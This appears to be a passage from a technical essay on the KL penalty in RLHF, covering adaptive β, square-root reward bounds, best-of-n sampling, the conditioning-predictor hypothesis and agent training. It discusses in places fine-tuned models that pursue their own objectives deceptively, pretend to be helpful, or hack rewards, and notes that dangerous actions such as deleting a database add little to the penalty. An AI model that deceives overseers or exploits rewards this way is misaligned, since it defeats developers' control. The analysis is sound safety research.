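β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

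β rises by up to 2% per update when the policy moves too far from π0, and falls by up to 2% when it stays too close. The best policy within a fixed distance still has the form π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z for some β. But a developer who sets β this way is controlling how far the model moves, not estimating how strong the evidence in the reward is.

### Reward and the square root of the divergence

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) reported the square-root relation mentioned earlier, which is one answer to how much reward a model can gain within a given KL limit. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian perspective "remains to be developed" to explain this relation.

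The formula for p gives the relation exactly when rewards are normally distributed. For other rewards, it gives the relation approximately when β is large: the gain is then about s · √(2 KL), where s is again the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. In the toy case, s is 0.78:

| β | Gain in average reward | KL from reference | s · √(2 KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.003 | 0.062 |
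| 1 | 0.650 | 0.323 | 0.628 |
| 0.1 | 1.300 | 1.609 | 1.401 |

A later explanation covers every policy. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the square root is an upper limit on the gain if the reward is *sub-Gaussian* under the reference model. This means that, for some σ and every number λ,

log(average of exp(λ(r − m)) over π0) ≤ λ²σ²/2

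where m is the average reward of the reference model. The limit follows from the identity for J. No policy's J exceeds β log Z, and the sub-Gaussian condition with λ = 1/β limits β log Z to m + σ²/(2β). Therefore

gain ≤ β · KL(π || π0) + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, whatever value the developer used in training. The right side is smallest at β = σ/√(2 KL), which gives

gain ≤ σ · √(2 KL(π || π0))

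Rewards between 0 and 2 are sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, so no policy in the toy case with a divergence of 0.323 can gain more than 0.80. The target at β = 1 gains 0.65.

The limit also applies to best-of-n sampling, which involves no training and simply keeps the highest-reward response out of n drawn from the reference model. Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, the resulting policy's divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this bound is 1.84, so the gain is at most 1.92σ. If rewards are normally distributed, the actual gain is 1.77σ.

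Mroueh concludes that only a reward with fatter tails can beat the limit, not a better training algorithm. A training run can stay well below the limit if it diverges in ways that don't raise the reward, such as adopting a new style. If a run's gain follows the square root of the divergence throughout, it stays at a roughly constant fraction of the limit, and the theorem doesn't explain why. The limit applies to all policies, so this square-root relation doesn't favour either view of what fine-tuning is for.

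### Is the fine-tuned model a conditioned predictor?

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) use the Bayesian view to argue about safety. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the text that the world would produce, and a prompt as a condition on that prediction. Their *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that a model fine-tuned by RLHF is still such a predictor, conditioned on something associated with high reward, rather than, for example, an agent that pursues high reward.

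A predictor and an agent would call for different precautions. With a predictor, developers could look for a safe condition and design the reward to select it. An agent might keep pursuing its own objective, perhaps deceptively, whatever condition they chose. Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

The formula for p seems to support it. The Bayesian reading given earlier, for β = 1 and rewards that are never positive, extends to every β and every reward with an upper limit r_max. Draw a response y from the reference model, accept it with probability

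exp((r(y) − r_max)/β)

and otherwise draw again. The accepted responses follow p exactly. In the toy case, the acceptance rates of A, B and C are again 0.135, 0.368 and 1 at β = 1, and they are 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 1 at β = 0.1.

However, a similar construction works for almost any policy. Let M be the largest value of π(y)/π0(y), and accept y with probability π(y)/(M · π0(y)). The policy that swaps the probabilities of A and C has M = 2.5 and acceptance rates of 0.16, 0.4 and 1. A policy that always gives instructions for making a poison is also an exact conditional, as long as the reference model could produce those instructions. We therefore learn almost nothing about a policy from the fact that it is a conditional. The hypothesis is informative only if the condition is meaningful and the network works by predicting what would follow from it.

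Acceptance alone is a biased coin toss, but it sometimes corresponds to a fact about the output. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the reward is 1 if a camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise, so maximising reward amounts to conditioning on the image containing a cat. If the reward is how beautiful people find the image, the condition could be that the world is more beautiful than usual, or that someone is trying to please the rater. Similarly, a reward for helpfulness fits both a helpful AI and an AI that pretends to be helpful. Such conditions can be consistent with the same reward in training but imply different behaviour elsewhere.

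One proposal is to ask people for the probability that a response has some yes-or-no property and use its logarithm as the reward. At β = 1, the acceptance rate then equals that probability. At other values of β, the two differ. If people give two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the first is 1.8 times as likely to be accepted at β = 1, but 357 times as likely at β = 0.1.

The choice of condition also determines how much harm an error in the reward can do, even when the model is conditioned exactly. Suppose a million ordinary responses are equally probable and have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 10, while one faulty response, as probable as each of the others, has a reward of 1,000. Conditioning on a reward above 9.9 leaves about 10,000 ordinary responses and the faulty one, which then appears about once in 10,000 samples. With the exponential rule, β must be at least 72 to keep the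 faulty response's probability below one half. Then the best ordinary response is only 15% more probable than the worst, so training barely favours better responses.

A network that reproduces p on every training prompt might still not work internally as a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways fine-tuning could turn a predictor into an agent. If the result depends strongly on where training starts, gradient descent might keep the machinery the model used to predict goal-directed people, repurpose it to choose the model's own actions, and discard the rest. If the starting point matters little and training favours simple solutions, the result might be an agent with a simple goal, because such an agent can work out what earns reward, whereas a predictor has to store a complicated condition. They think a KL penalty, or some further pretraining during RLHF, could help in the first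 case by forcing the model to remain a good general predictor.

The evidence about trained models is indirect. Hubinger and colleagues regard mode collapse as a sign that RLHF departs from the Bayesian limit, and perhaps in more worrying ways too. But p itself has little variety when β is small, so detecting a departure would require comparing a model with its own target. Hubinger and colleagues also discuss 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which larger models mostly started from a higher true reward and didn't gain more from optimisation. One would expect this if RLHF conditions a prior that improves with scale, although Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that rival hypotheses may predict the same.

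In the same experiments, an explicit KL penalty raised the measured reward, but not the true reward, at a given distance from the reference model. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that stopping training early may restrain a policy about as well as the penalty does, even though the theorem about p doesn't cover early stopping.

### Training without the penalty

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. Many developers have dropped the penalty for such tasks, which helps show that its purpose is to limit that exploitation. *Lecture 10* shows a run in which OLMo-2-7B, a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning, was trained by GRPO with no penalty (β = 0). Over about a million attempts, its reward climbed while its divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern the lecture calls healthy. Shah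 and colleagues' results also favour a weaker penalty, since a larger β consistently lowered their models' scores.

The usual argument for dropping the KL penalty is that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that this often applies to models that haven't yet had supervised fine-tuning, and that a model that already reasons well can lose more by moving away from its starting point. In its long training runs, a KL penalty maintained the policy's entropy better than the alternatives, including a higher sampling temperature. The paper also credits the penalty with reducing overfitting to spurious rewards, which can occur even when a program checks the outputs.

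But the penalty gradually came to dominate the loss, and the policy almost stopped changing. *Scaling Up RL* therefore periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a penalty towards a regularly updated reference, but does so to slow the policy down. It rewards a model for reaching the answer in fewer reasoning tokens, and a policy that changes too fast under this reward learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason.

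Resetting the reference model each round makes the penalty control how fast the model changes rather than how far it ends up from the original. As with REBEL's changing reference, k fully trained rounds with penalty β are equivalent to one round with penalty β/k. Formally, the result is still the original model conditioned on evidence, but that evidence gets stronger with every round.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets worked better than either using a smaller β from the start or lowering β whenever the reward stopped rising. So the benefit of resets must come partly from the path that training takes, which the formula for p doesn't describe.

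The paper proposes replacing the KL penalty with *gradient regularisation*, which discourages large gradients and so favours parameters where small changes make little difference. This worked better than keeping the KL penalty or removing it, both in RLHF and in mathematics. The RLHF result weakens the double dissociation, because it shows that a policy can be trained successfully on a learned reward without a divergence in the objective, if something else restrains it. However, good performance doesn't show that such a policy's outputs stay varied. As the proof experiments showed, a developer who will sample many attempts still has a reason to want a distribution.

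### Agents that act over many steps

An agent that browses the web or runs programs has a policy that gives a distribution over actions for each situation it may meet. Training can penalise each of these distributions for diverging from a reference, π0. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, defines such an objective. At each step, the objective subtracts β · log(π/π0) for the chosen action from the reward, where π0 may come from a language model, human knowledge or learned workflows.

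With agents, maximising KL-penalised reward is no longer the same as conditioning on acceptance, because of the luck problem mentioned earlier. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to take a safe action, which earns 1, or a gamble, which earns 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The gamble earns 0.9 on average. At β = 1, the policy that maximises J weights each action by the exponential of its average reward, so it gambles 47% of the time. Conditioning on acceptance weights each action by the average of the exponential of its reward, so 71% of accepted runs contain the gamble, and a policy that copied this figure would gamble too often.

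The penalty also measures changes in actions, although people care about outcomes. For this reason, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suggests that updates should change the distribution over outcomes as little as possible. A dangerous change in behaviour can add much less to the penalty than a harmless one. If an agent raises its probability of deleting a database from 0.01% to 1%, the KL divergence at that step is only 0.036. If it always uses a harmless synonym that the reference model would choose 10% of the time, the divergence is 2.3, more than sixty times as much.
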